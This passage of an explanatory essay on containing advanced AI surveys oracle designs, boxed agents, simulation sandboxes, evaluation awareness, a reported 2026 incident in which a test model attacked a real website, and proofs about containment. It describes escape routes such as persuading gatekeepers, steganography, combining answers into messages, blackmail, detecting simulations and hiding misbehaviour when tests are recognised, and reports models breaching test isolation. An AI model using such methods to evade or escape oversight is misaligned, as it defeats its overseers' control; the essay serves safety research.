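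Nobody can turn these figures into a probability that a gatekeeper would give way. The participants were giving opinions about politics and had little reason to be on guard, while a gatekeeper has to take an action with serious consequences. But a researcher may work with a system for weeks rather than nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues finished their experiments in May 2025, and today's models are much more capable.

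### Systems that only answer questions

An oracle is an AI system allowed only to answer questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyses ways to control one, and a shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, explains why an oracle should be easier to make safe than a system that acts on its own. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would disagree about what an independent AI should do in the world, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. An oracle's developers would therefore have far less to specify.

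The companion paper proposes several precautions. Developers can limit the oracle's answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", and reset it after each run so that it cannot carry out a long plan. They can put the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate, since a lie works only if they all happen to tell the same one. They can also ask questions that people could answer with enough time, and check a random selection of the answers. They have to make the selection after the oracle has answered, because an oracle that knew which answers they would check could be honest only in those.

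If the developers check 1,000 answers in this way and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the oracle gets less than 0.3% of such questions wrong. That is excellent for most purposes, but it still allows nearly 300 wrong answers in 100,000, and an oracle trying to escape might need only one. The check also doesn't measure accuracy on questions too hard for people, which are the main reason to build a superhuman oracle.

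In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argues that any optimiser much more powerful than people is dangerous if it does not share their values, even if it only "wants to answer questions". An oracle rewarded for accuracy, for instance, might earn more reward by making the world easier to predict. The precautions above limit what such a system can do to pursue its goals, but do not change those goals.

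According to Babcock and colleagues, *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) classifies levels of communication by how much information they share, and introduces the idea of "safe questions" to ask a confined system. The paper also proposes a protocol to prevent steganography, which means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. Yampolskiy aimed only for confinement that might delay the harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from its answers.

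Grading the official channel is not enough if messages can reach people in other ways. Babcock and colleagues want developers to warn untrained staff who work near a system, and to look for every place where it could leave text for them. If a tripwire alarm reports exactly what the system did, the system can also send a message through its choice of actions, so the alarm may have to leave out the details.

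### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle may only pick an answer from a list that people have written and judged safe. As a worst case, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and knows a message that would get it released. The oracle cannot send that message unless it is on the list.

For example, the developers might list 20 companies and ask which one's shares will do best over the next week. They wait a week, rank the companies by performance, and pay the oracle according to this rule:

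R = (20 − rank) / (20 − 1)

The oracle earns a reward of 1 for naming the best performer, about 0.95 for the second best and 0 for the worst. It does best by naming the company with the highest expected rank.

One choice among 20 equally likely answers carries log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, which is less than one randomly chosen letter of the alphabet. No single answer can therefore contain an argument. But ten such choices carry about 43 bits and allow 20¹⁰, or roughly 10 trillion, combinations, which is enough to spell any nine-letter word. Limiting each answer therefore protects people only if the answers can't be combined into a message.

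Armstrong and O'Rourke address this by requiring that the oracle maximize only the reward for its current answer, and that developers settle that reward before asking anything else. The oracle then gains nothing by using one answer to prepare for the next. They illustrate the danger with a question that has 1,024 possible answers. Answering it takes 10 bits, but the developers trust only messages of up to 5 bits, so they could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. If they can grade the halves only together, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message and both can gain from the escape. If they can grade the first half alone, they can reward and shut down the first oracle before starting the second.

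The answers to many useful questions are harder to grade. If developers ask an oracle which research project to fund, they will never see how the projects they didn't fund would have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does. Developers can then grade the answer, but they have to pay for a second project.

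Capping the number of bits in an answer limits how elaborate the message can be, but not how much harm it can cause. If the oracle chooses from a list of 20 chemical compounds and one is a slow poison, it needs only 4.3 bits to recommend the poison. Publishing an answer can also make it true. Investors who hear that the oracle has picked a company may buy its shares and push up the price, and the oracle is then rewarded for a rise it caused. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the same after the answer is published.

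### Answers that nobody reads

Their second design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the reward for influencing readers. It can give answers of any length. It works as follows:

1. The developers ask for a number that a computer can later check, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle answers, and a random process decides whether to hide the answer. It might do so once in a hundred times.
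3. If the answer is not hidden, the developers shut the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then do they read what it wrote.
4. If the answer is hidden, nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits for the real result and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward rule is:

R = I × S(F, o)

Here *I* is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true value, *o* is the oracle's answer and *S* is a score for accuracy. One suitable score is −(*F* − *o*)², the squared error with a minus sign. If the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, an answer of 6 gives an average score of −4, while an answer of 8 gives −8. The oracle gets its highest average score by honestly reporting the average value it expects.

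The oracle gets no reward for an answer that persuades a reader to release it, because *I* is zero whenever there is a reader. It therefore answers as if nobody will read the answer. This also removes the incentive for self-fulfilling predictions, which *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) identifies as a problem when people ask about future risks. These people want a warning they can use to prevent the harm, but a system rewarded for predicting the actual outcome would get more reward if the harm it warned of happened.

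The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if its answer stayed hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction was public, a company made 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the figure predicted. A company that would otherwise have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden answers but not for public ones.

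The design needs an automated grader that the oracle can't manipulate, and the oracle must not be able to affect which answers are hidden. When an answer is hidden, the developers have to act as if they had never asked the question. If they put the same question to a second oracle, the first may predict what happens after people read the second one's reply. For a question such as whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even when the oracle's answer is hidden. If the process hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns only from that one.

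*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant that hides answers only in the world model the oracle uses for planning. Developers then do not have to discard real answers, but they need a system whose planning they can specify in that much detail.

### An agent with no reason to leave the room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) applies a similar idea to an agent that can hold a conversation. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. BoMAI chooses its words to maximise its total reward for the current session, or episode, and gives no weight to rewards in later episodes.

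If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step earns zero. An agent that persuades the operator to leave after the fourth step of a ten-step episode therefore loses up to 6 points. Nothing the operator then does outside, even putting the agent in charge of the world, can raise the agent's reward, because the episode is already over.

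Storing the rewards in the computer's memory creates a loophole. The agent might suppose that the stored number counts, rather than the number the operator typed. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that later alters the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two numbers have always matched, so the agent cannot learn from experience which one counts.

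Cohen and colleagues close the loophole by setting the agent's initial beliefs. The agent considers many models of how its words lead to rewards, and starts with less confidence in those that need more memory to simulate an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's initial weight by a number β between 0 and 1. If β is one half, needing ten more units reduces a model's initial weight to 1/1,024 of what it would otherwise be. A model in which outside events affect the reward has to simulate the outside world as well as the room, so it should need more memory.

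Their theorem says that, as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that the agent will eventually use only models in which outside events cannot affect its current reward. They also prove that it will eventually earn at least as much as a human mentor whom it consults while learning. The safety result rests on these assumptions:

- The true model of the world is among those that the agent considers from the start. The result about the mentor also requires this of the mentor's way of acting.
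- Any sufficiently accurate model in which the agent could gain from outside events needs more memory than the true one.
- The room lets no information out while the door is closed.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The first assumption makes the agent impossible to build as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. Cohen and colleagues offer some indirect evidence for the second. Among the better programs on a public leaderboard for simulated tasks, those built for larger environments used more memory. Whether the last two assumptions hold depends on the engineers who isolate the computer.

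The theorem also gives no date by which the agent becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn that opening the door ends its rewards well before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there. That expectation is reasonable for an agent that starts out ignorant and sees only a room. But language models learn about the outside world first, from vast amounts of text, before anyone rewards them for a task. A 2021 follow-up, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, still offers only informal arguments about the period before the guarantee takes effect.

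All the designs that rely on reward share a more basic problem. BoMAI maximises its current reward because its designers wrote that rule into the algorithm. Developers of today's models use rewards only to train them, and a trained model may pursue something other than reward. If a model has goals of its own concerning events outside the room, ending the episode when the door opens does not reduce its motive to persuade the operator.

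Even if BoMAI works perfectly, it is rewarded for convincing the operator rather than for being right. Cohen and colleagues consider this manageable, since developers can discover a bad answer and try again. They take more seriously the possibility of blackmail, in which the agent might demand a high reward by threatening to cause harm outside. They argue that the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing. That works only if operators know when they are carrying out the agent's plan, and an operator who does nothing also gives up any useful advice the agent gave.

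### What a narrow channel costs

A few bits can be very valuable when people already have a good list of options. If a laboratory has 20 candidate drugs and can afford to test one, a reliable oracle could save years of work by identifying the best candidate, which takes only about 4.3 bits. The developers lose little by restricting the channel, because the answer they need is short and the trial will test it.

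Most of what people want from AI is longer than a 4.3-bit answer. A 40-kilobyte program, perhaps a thousand lines, contains 320,000 bits before compression. An oracle limited to 4.3 bits per answer would have to answer about 74,000 questions to deliver it, and the developers would have to grade each answer before asking the next question. The counterfactual design allows longer answers, but the developers would then need an automatic way to judge a program that nobody had used.

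The mismatch is worse for agents, because developers value them for the actions they take. An agent that repairs software may run hundreds of commands, and each result determines what it should do next. Hiding a command and grading it later would stop the work, and having a person approve every command would remove much of the reason for using an agent. Developers can still limit which computers a command reaches, or have the agent practise where its commands affect nothing real.

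## Simulated environments as containers and as tests

An agent can run hundreds of commands without affecting anything real if they all take effect in a simulated environment. Developers use these environments to contain, train and test a system, often all at once. Containment and testing conflict because a simulation is safest as a container when the system has no information about the real world, but test results are most informative when the simulation closely resembles it.

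### A world that no information enters

In 2009 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that people should create advanced AI inside virtual worlds and study its behaviour there before giving it access to anything real. He called the ideal version a "leakproof singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical runaway process in which each generation of AI designs a more intelligent one. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a report on the talk that introduced the idea, Chalmers's rules were to create the AI in a simulated world, provide no "red pills", allow no external input and go slowly. In the film *The Matrix*, a red pill lets someone inside a simulation wake up outside it, so the second rule means that nothing done inside the world should be able to release the system.

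The rule against input is much harder to follow. In 2010 Chalmers argued that a system far more intelligent than people could work out human psychology from conversations or texts, and then persuade people to release it. Even without talking to anyone, a system that had read human writing and suspected that people were watching might get out by behaving in whatever way would make them release it. The developers would therefore have to keep information about people out of the simulated world. They could never do this completely, because features of their design, such as a strange physical law or a suspiciously convenient landscape, might reveal something about them.

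Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless. People learn nothing from a simulation unless they observe it, and observing it lets the simulated world affect ours. He thought that a vastly superhuman system that tried to leave would almost certainly succeed. He still recommended virtual worlds for the first human-level systems and their early successors, because people might get some time to observe the systems safely and because giving them robot bodies looked worse.

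How developers build the simulated world also affects what a system can do there. Simulating a whole physical world, including its inhabitants' brains, would take enormous computing power. Chalmers suggested simulating a simple world and running the AI systems' thinking as separate programs, much as video games do with their characters. Inhabitants who examined their own bodies would find no brain. They would also find it harder to rewrite their own programs, which would slow any runaway self-improvement. Chalmers thought that switching off the simulation would be a form of genocide if the inhabitants were conscious, so developers who disliked the results might have to slow it down instead.

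### Simboxes and restricted training text

*Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) describes a testing programme that uses this kind of world. A simbox, short for simulation sandbox, is a simulated world in which developers compare designs for AI agents by how intelligent and how altruistic the agents become. An agent is altruistic to the extent that it promotes what other agents value or increases their power to act.

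Agents would grow up together in the simbox, learning, cooperating and competing to survive. They would know nothing about computers, and a simulated world with medieval technology would be enough. The simbox's designers would steer agents into situations where one agent's choice greatly affects others, and human judges outside would score that choice. The judges could also read the agents' thoughts. Because information would flow only out of the simbox, the agents would never see their scores or know they were being judged, so they could not learn to please the judges.

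In the most demanding test, an agent acquires overwhelming magical power over its world. It can bring all the other agents back to life and empower them permanently, at the cost of its own life, or it can rule forever at their expense. Cannell meant this choice to represent the decision a superintelligent system might one day make about humanity. The developers could also take the other agents out of several finished worlds and ask each one which winner's world it would rather live in.

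Simboxes need not cost much more than ordinary research. Developers who try 20 designs have to train 20 agents with or without simboxes. Using simboxes adds one more run, in which they retrain the best design on information about the real world. This raises the training cost by about 5% if all the runs are the same size.

The proposal is also weakest at the final run. The agent that behaved well stays in the simbox, and the one that developers release shares its design but has had a different upbringing, so it might have learned different values. Cannell accepts that simboxes are not sufficient for safety, and compares them to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image-recognition systems. Success on ImageNet predicted success elsewhere fairly well, but an image-recognition system that does worse in the field only mislabels some photographs.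 A powerful agent that is less altruistic than the one tested might do something irreversible, so simboxes are more useful for rejecting designs than for approving them.

Altruism may not be the best trait to test for either. *A way to make solving alignment 10 000 times easier*, an essay that adopts the simbox, argues instead for an agent that follows people's orders and listens when they object.

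An easier way to keep a system ignorant is to restrict what it reads. *The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus* (Variengien, 2024) considers developers who want help designing medicines from an AI that might also be able to design biological weapons or manipulate people. They would translate a large collection of scientific writing into Sumerian, an extinct language of ancient Mesopotamia, and train the scientist AI on nothing else. The operators would communicate with it only through a second, less capable AI, which would translate its answers into English only if they concerned medical research.

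The Sumerian text would still reveal a lot about people, because medical research describes human bodies, hospitals and drug trials in any language. The language barrier mainly limits what the scientist can tell people without the translator, so the proposal is closer to a narrow output channel than to Chalmers's world. It also depends on the translator recognising a dangerous answer, even if the scientist has presented it as medicine.

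Both proposals require developers to start from scratch, because today's language models have already been trained on text about AI companies, computer security and, presumably, plans for keeping AI in simulations. A model like this would retain that knowledge in a simulated medieval village, and would probably infer within a few sentences that it was in a game or a test.

Developers could try to train a new model on text that never mentions computers or AI. They would have to find every revealing passage in a very large collection, and the resulting model would be useless for most of what customers want. A model that writes software has to understand computers, and much of that knowledge would also help it escape from the computer it runs on.

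### Doubt about being in a simulation

Even a system that knows all about our world might be unsure whether it is in that world or in a simulation of it. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this doubt alone could make a system cautious. A system that suspects its apparent freedom is simulated, and that the people running the simulation will shut it down if it seizes power, has a reason to behave well even when it is really free. Developers would only need a simulation realistic enough to keep the system unsure, rather than a perfect replica of the world.

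A simple calculation shows when this might work. Let *p* be the probability that the system assigns to being in a simulation. Let *c* be the value it places on cooperating, and *s* the value it places on seizing power in the real world. If seizing power in a simulation gains it nothing, it does better to cooperate when:

c > (1 − *p*) × s

If seizing power would be worth twice as much to the system as cooperating, it will cooperate as long as it thinks it is probably in a simulation. If seizing power would be worth 1,000 times as much, it will cooperate only if it is more than 99.9% sure it is in one. The argument therefore works best for systems whose goals are easy to satisfy and fails for those that want as much as possible of something, which are the kind people worry about most.

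It might also be hard to keep a superintelligent system unsure whether it is in a simulation. The real world is much larger than any simulation people could build, and it contains far more computing power than the system itself. The system could check by requesting a calculation too large for its developers' machines and verifying the answer, or by making some trades on a stock market and seeing whether thousands of people responded in believable detail. The developers could fake such results only by altering what the system remembered or concluded, and they would have to keep doing so as it became more intelligent. If they understood its thinking well enough to do that, they could probably give it safe goals and would not need to deceive it.

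Bostrom's argument also requires the system to expect that the people running the simulation will punish it for causing harm. This matters for present-day testing because a system that expects them to reward harm instead will be less careful if it doubts that the world is real.

### OpenAI's offline copy of the web

The replicas developers use today have a more modest purpose than Chalmers's. OpenAI's offline world keeps models off live websites, but it contains a lot of information about people because it consists largely of their web pages.

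OpenAI says in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) that its models can still learn to browse, search and use applications in the offline world. A model learning to compare train fares, for example, could practise choosing search terms, following links and reading timetables, skills that should carry over to live websites. According to Engadget, the company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and most evaluations.

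A stored page shows a website only as it was when it was copied. If the site sells tickets, the fares will be out of date, and the model can't buy one unless the developers have built a working imitation of the booking system. It also won't meet a seller who changes the price or a customer service agent who misunderstands the request. OpenAI uses simulated versions of the web as well as stored copies, according to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage. Simulations can fill some of the gaps, but the developers have to decide how each one responds, and they may leave out the events that cause trouble in practice.

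OpenAI acknowledges that internet access helped teach models web skills. IANS reports that the company removed it because it also gave capable, misaligned agents opportunities to affect outside systems. TechCrunch noted that nobody yet knows how well training without it will work compared with training on the live web.

The offline environment still needs a secure boundary. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company kept some outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication, and that its test agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services. OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still depends on outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. A model had already found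 a way out through a misconfiguration on 20 September.

The copy can work as a container even if the model recognizes that it isn't real. Such recognition becomes a problem when developers also use the copy to find out how the model would behave elsewhere. Many clues can reveal that the environment is simulated. For instance, the model may notice that no page is newer than a certain date, or that no order it places ever arrives.

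### Tests that a model recognises

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. People worried about it before anyone had measured it. In the online discussion *Closing the feedback loop on AI safety research*, one participant said the consensus was that simulation might not help much with safety, because an AI could infer that it was in a simulation and behave differently.

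In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well language models could recognise tests. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models to judge which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. A score of 0.83 means that, given one random test and one random real case, the model has an 83% chance of rating the test as more likely to be a test. Guessing would score 0.5. Models and people both did better on transcripts of agents doing tasks than on ordinary chats.

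That experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they consider the possibility unprompted. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the model spontaneously mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. It may have suspected a test more often, since a model can suspect one without mentioning it. Anthropic's researchers also suppressed some of the internal activity associated with recognising tests, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often. This is better evidence that recognition was affecting its behaviour than the remarks are. Both sets of figures are more than a year old, and today's models are much more capable, so they can probably recognise tests more reliably.

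A simple calculation shows how this affects what developers can conclude. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a new model is a concealer, which would misbehave in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and an 80% chance that it is harmless. They run 1,000 tests and see no misbehaviour.

| Share of tests that a concealer recognises | Chance that a concealer passes all 1,000 | Probability that the model is a concealer, after it passes |
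|---|---|---|
| None | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 90% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 61% | 13% |
| All | 100% | 20% |

Developers don't need to fool a model in every test, provided they can run many tests. Suppose a model hides its bad behaviour whenever it recognises a test. If it fails to recognise one test in ten, 1,000 tests are still very informative, because about 100 of them would catch it off guard. If it recognises every test, a perfect record doesn't help developers distinguish it from a safe model, however many tests they run.

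The calculation is optimistic in assuming that the tests a concealer fails to recognise offer as much temptation as the others. Tests that offer the model stolen passwords or an unguarded way out may be the easiest to spot, while tests that look like ordinary work may give it nothing to misuse. Developers could then run thousands of convincing tests and still learn little about the behaviour they fear.

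Misbehaviour is also hard to interpret when the model recognises that it is being tested. The model might do the same in a real situation, or it might have treated the test as a game in which nobody could get hurt.

OpenAI says that test conditions will never perfectly match real use, and that developers should therefore follow their tests with a limited, monitored release that they can pause or reverse. Real users provide evidence that simulation can't, but developers still have to notice misbehaviour when it occurs, and some users will be exposed to the model before anyone knows how it behaves with them.

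### A real website in a simulated exercise

In July 2026 a model made the opposite error and mistook part of the real world for a simulation. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, was running capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player finds hidden information by exploiting weaknesses in a simulated network. Irregular intended the models to have no internet access and told them they had none. But according to OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026), the test environment was misconfigured, and the models could reach the public internet.

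In one exercise, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. The model attacked the real site, apparently through a basic security weakness, then found and used credentials for operating it. Irregular told OpenAI about the incident on 29 July, paused the evaluations and notified those affected. When OpenAI published its account on 4 August, Irregular's investigation had found no effects beyond the site's own data, but the audit was still under way. Models from other companies were involved in related incidents in the same test environment.

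On this account, the model did what its testers had asked. They had given it a target and told it that nothing outside the simulation was within reach, and there was no obvious sign that this was wrong. Better alignment might have helped a little, for example if the model had checked why a fictional company had such a complete website. But a working network barrier would have protected the site whether or not the model treated it as real. Testers can also avoid this mix-up by giving fictional targets names with endings such as ".test", which internet standards reserve for such uses and no public website can use.

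Bostrom's cautious system behaves well because it might be in a simulation where harm brings punishment, whereas in a hacking exercise a successful attack earns a high score. The more confident a model is that it is in such an exercise, the less reason it has to hold back. Training models on many such exercises might therefore teach them to treat unfamiliar systems as permitted targets, and the problem would get worse as simulated websites became harder to tell from real ones.

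Developers could tell models to treat every system as real unless they have proof that it isn't. This would reduce the risk to outsiders but make hacking exercises less useful, since a model that held back would appear less capable than it was. Irregular's exercise was meant to measure capability, so it needed both a model that didn't hold back and a reliable barrier.

### How weak evidence limits a claim about deployment

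*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) offers a rule for how strong a conclusion about the real world a developer may draw from testing a model in a simulation. It treats a sandbox as an experiment with a boundary, whose results hold only under certain assumptions. These may include that the simulation represents the right features of the world and that the records capture what went wrong.

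They distinguish 15 kinds of evidence that a test environment can provide, such as complete records, realistic timing, resistance to attack and a demonstrated match between simulated and real results. A reviewer grades each kind as Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong in relation to one particular claim. If the available information is too unclear to support a grade, the reviewer counts that evidence as Absent. The reviewer then selects every kind of evidence that the claim cannot do without. The claim can be no stronger than the lowest grade among them:

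L(D) = the minimum of e(d), over every *d* in Rel(D)

Here *D* is the claim about deployment, Rel(D) is the set of necessary kinds of evidence, and e(d) is the grade for each one.

Suppose a company wants to let an agent manage customers' real accounts. The agent has done very well in WebArena, which provides working copies of websites, and in ToolSandbox, which provides simulated software tools. The company claims that the agent is safe to use on real accounts. Singh and colleagues work through a case like this, with the following grades:

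| Necessary evidence | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Records of what the agent did | Strong | The logs cover every step |
| Ability to repeat the test | Strong | The tasks have fixed versions |
| Resistance to attack | Weak | The tests leave out malicious instructions hidden in content that the agent reads |
| Match with real consequences | Weak | The tests leave out actions that nobody can undo |
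| Limits on the agent's power over real accounts | Absent | Nobody has shown that permission checks would restrain it |

The lowest grade is Absent, so the tests do not support the claim, however high the agent's score. Running ten times as many tasks would not change this, because it would only add to evidence already graded Strong.

The company could build permission checks for real accounts and test them thoroughly. If that raised the last grade to Strong, the claim as a whole would rise only to Weak, because two other grades would still be Weak. To raise the claim further, the company would have to improve both of those grades by adding attacks to its tests and finding out whether the agent behaves the same way with simulated accounts as with real ones. Evaluation awareness would matter most for that comparison, since a model that recognised the simulated accounts might treat real ones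 differently.

Alternatively, the company could claim only that the agent completes these tasks with these simulated tools. That claim doesn't cover real accounts, so the company would no longer need evidence about them. Singh and colleagues allow a claim to be narrowed this way, but they do not let a reviewer drop a kind of evidence just because its grade is inconvenient.

The assessment depends heavily on the judgement of whoever grades the evidence and decides which kinds are necessary. Singh and colleagues assigned the grades in the example themselves, for a described set-up, and ran no new experiments. Reviewers might disagree about whether a test is Weak or Moderate, but they would at least be disagreeing about a particular gap in the evidence.

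The rule also sets only an upper limit. Singh and colleagues say that it does not give a probability of safety, and that a claim can fail even if every grade is Strong, because problems can interact. The truth may be well below the limit. As a rough illustration, if a claim depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

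## What can be proved about containment

Unlike a test, which covers only the situations that developers try, a mathematical proof can cover every case. Some researchers have used proofs to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligent system, one far more capable than the best human minds. Others have proved that particular pieces of isolation software work. These results are compatible because predicting what a program will do is different from limiting what any program can do.

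### The halting problem and the test for harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues made the best-known impossibility argument in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), which a journal published in 2021. The argument builds on the halting problem, the problem of finding a procedure that can determine, in a finite time, whether any given program will ever stop on a given input. Running the program is not enough, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day or never.

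Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. If one existed, you could write a program that applied the procedure to its own code and then did the opposite of the prediction, making the prediction wrong.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result to harm. Suppose a function Harm(R, D) could always tell whether running a program R on an input D would harm people. Here R is the AI system and D is the state of the world. Take any program T with any input I, and build a new program, HaltHarm, with two steps:

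1. Run T on I in isolation, where it cannot hurt anyone.
2. If T stops, do something that harms people.

Suppose a procedure called Harm could determine whether any given program would harm people. HaltHarm is a program that runs another program, T, and then carries out a harmful act, so it harms people only if T stops. Running Harm on HaltHarm would therefore show whether T stops. Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program, so Harm cannot exist.

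For example, T might check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. To say whether HaltHarm was dangerous, a safety inspector would have to know whether such a number exists, a question that goes back to Christian Goldbach in 1742.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if a control strategy can stop it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and let it act otherwise. They assume that a superintelligent system could run any program that a computer can run. A controller would then have to compute the function Harm, which is impossible, so they conclude that containment is impossible too. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the difficulty to any yes-or-no question about what programs do, unless the answer is the same for every program. Alfonseca and colleagues suggest that people might not even be able to tell when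 a superintelligent machine had arrived.

### What the theorem leaves open

An air-gapped computer does not meet that definition of containment, because the air gap blocks harmless messages along with harmful ones. Alfonseca and colleagues mention complete isolation but object that it would give up the machine's benefits. Their theorem therefore rules out perfect safety with no loss of usefulness, but leaves open the possibility of safety with some loss of usefulness.

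One way to guarantee containment is to use a test that sometimes refuses safe programs. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (2025) describes a checker that accepts only programs built from an approved subset of a processor's instructions. It can refuse a harmless program that uses an instruction outside that subset, but it doesn't need to work out what a program is for. The developers have proved that every program it accepts stays inside its own area of memory. Earlier versions, which had no such proof, contained errors because some approved instructions had effects that the developers had not noticed.

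People can also prove things about particular programs, even when no method works for all of them. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, the very simple machines that write the most symbols before stopping. No procedure can identify them at every size. In 2016 about 40 machines with five internal states were still unresolved, and an online collaboration settled them all in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. But success at one size gives little reason to expect it at the next, since the six-state record holder in 2016 ran for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

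*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models are easier to check than arbitrary programs in one respect. A single pass through an ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of steps, so it always stops. Someone could in principle check its output for every possible input, but this is impractical because even a 300-bit input, about 40 characters, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

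Melo and colleagues therefore suggest having a second program check each output as it appears and replace anything unacceptable with a safe default. This guarantees that every output passes the check, but nobody knows how to write a check that recognises all harm to people. The guarantee can also fail when a developer runs the model in a loop as an agent, because the loop may never end. A fixed limit on the number of steps prevents this.

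A barrier avoids the need to predict what a program will do. A computer with no network connection cannot send anything over a network, whatever program it runs, and we can know this without solving the halting problem. In the proof, HaltHarm can always carry out its harmful act, but a barrier is meant to make such acts impossible. Prediction is needed again when people act on a system's answers, because someone then has to judge what those answers might lead to.

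### Yampolskiy's case that AI is uncontrollable

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues more broadly that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any method. The argument concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself, and distinguishes four kinds of control. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
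- Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order, and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would be good for them.

Yampolskiy argues that none of these can provide both safety and control with 100% certainty. Explicit control fails because a machine can neither obey nor disobey the order "Disobey!" without contradiction. Delegated control puts the machine in charge, and its values might differ from ours even if they were in some sense better. The other two are compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.

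The "Disobey!" paradox resembles the halting argument. It shows that no machine can obey every conceivable order, but that is no reason to expect trouble with the orders people actually want to give. A machine that responded to "Disobey!" by saying the order made no sense would be safe. The objection to delegated control is more serious, but it concerns how much authority people should hand over, and a system in a secure box does not have that authority.

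No engineered system meets a standard of 100% certainty. Yampolskiy replies that where humanity's existence is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". But a 1% chance of catastrophe is far better than a 10% chance, so an imperfect barrier can still be worth having. Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully verify a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe, and that limiting a more capable system's abilities could keep its risk low. The remaining disagreement is about how capable a system a barrier can safely contain, and none of these proofs settles it.

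Gumbau Mezquita (2026) states in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can determine, for every system that rewrites its own code, whether it will still be safe after the next change. Having a second AI supervise the first doesn't help, because someone would have to verify the supervisor too. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can in principle check one fixed system on fixed hardware, although this might take impractically long.

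The result concerns checks on the AI system itself. A program that rewrites its own code inside a virtual machine still runs inside that machine. The problem would apply to the barrier only if the AI could change the barrier too, for example because the developer used the AI to update the isolation software.

### How to prove that a barrier works

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification in every situation the specification covers. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms each step. The classic example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009, its developers proved that its code does what its specification describes and nothing more. They have since proved that, under this specification, programs cannot read or change data without authority.

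A simplified version of the argument shows why the halting problem does not get in the way. Take the rule that no program can change memory it has no permission to change. The proof has two parts:

1. The rule holds when the kernel starts work.
2. If the rule holds before the kernel handles a request, it still holds afterwards, whatever the request was.

The rule therefore holds after any sequence of requests, however cleverly the contained system chooses them. The proof has to cover each kind of request that the kernel accepts, but not every program that might make them. The developers need to verify only the kernel, which is a restricted program. Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification because it works only for restricted programs and a superintelligent system would not be one, but that objection does not apply to verifying the kernel.

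### What the proof assumes

The seL4 project publishes its assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*, and other work by its developers adds detail. They fall into four groups:

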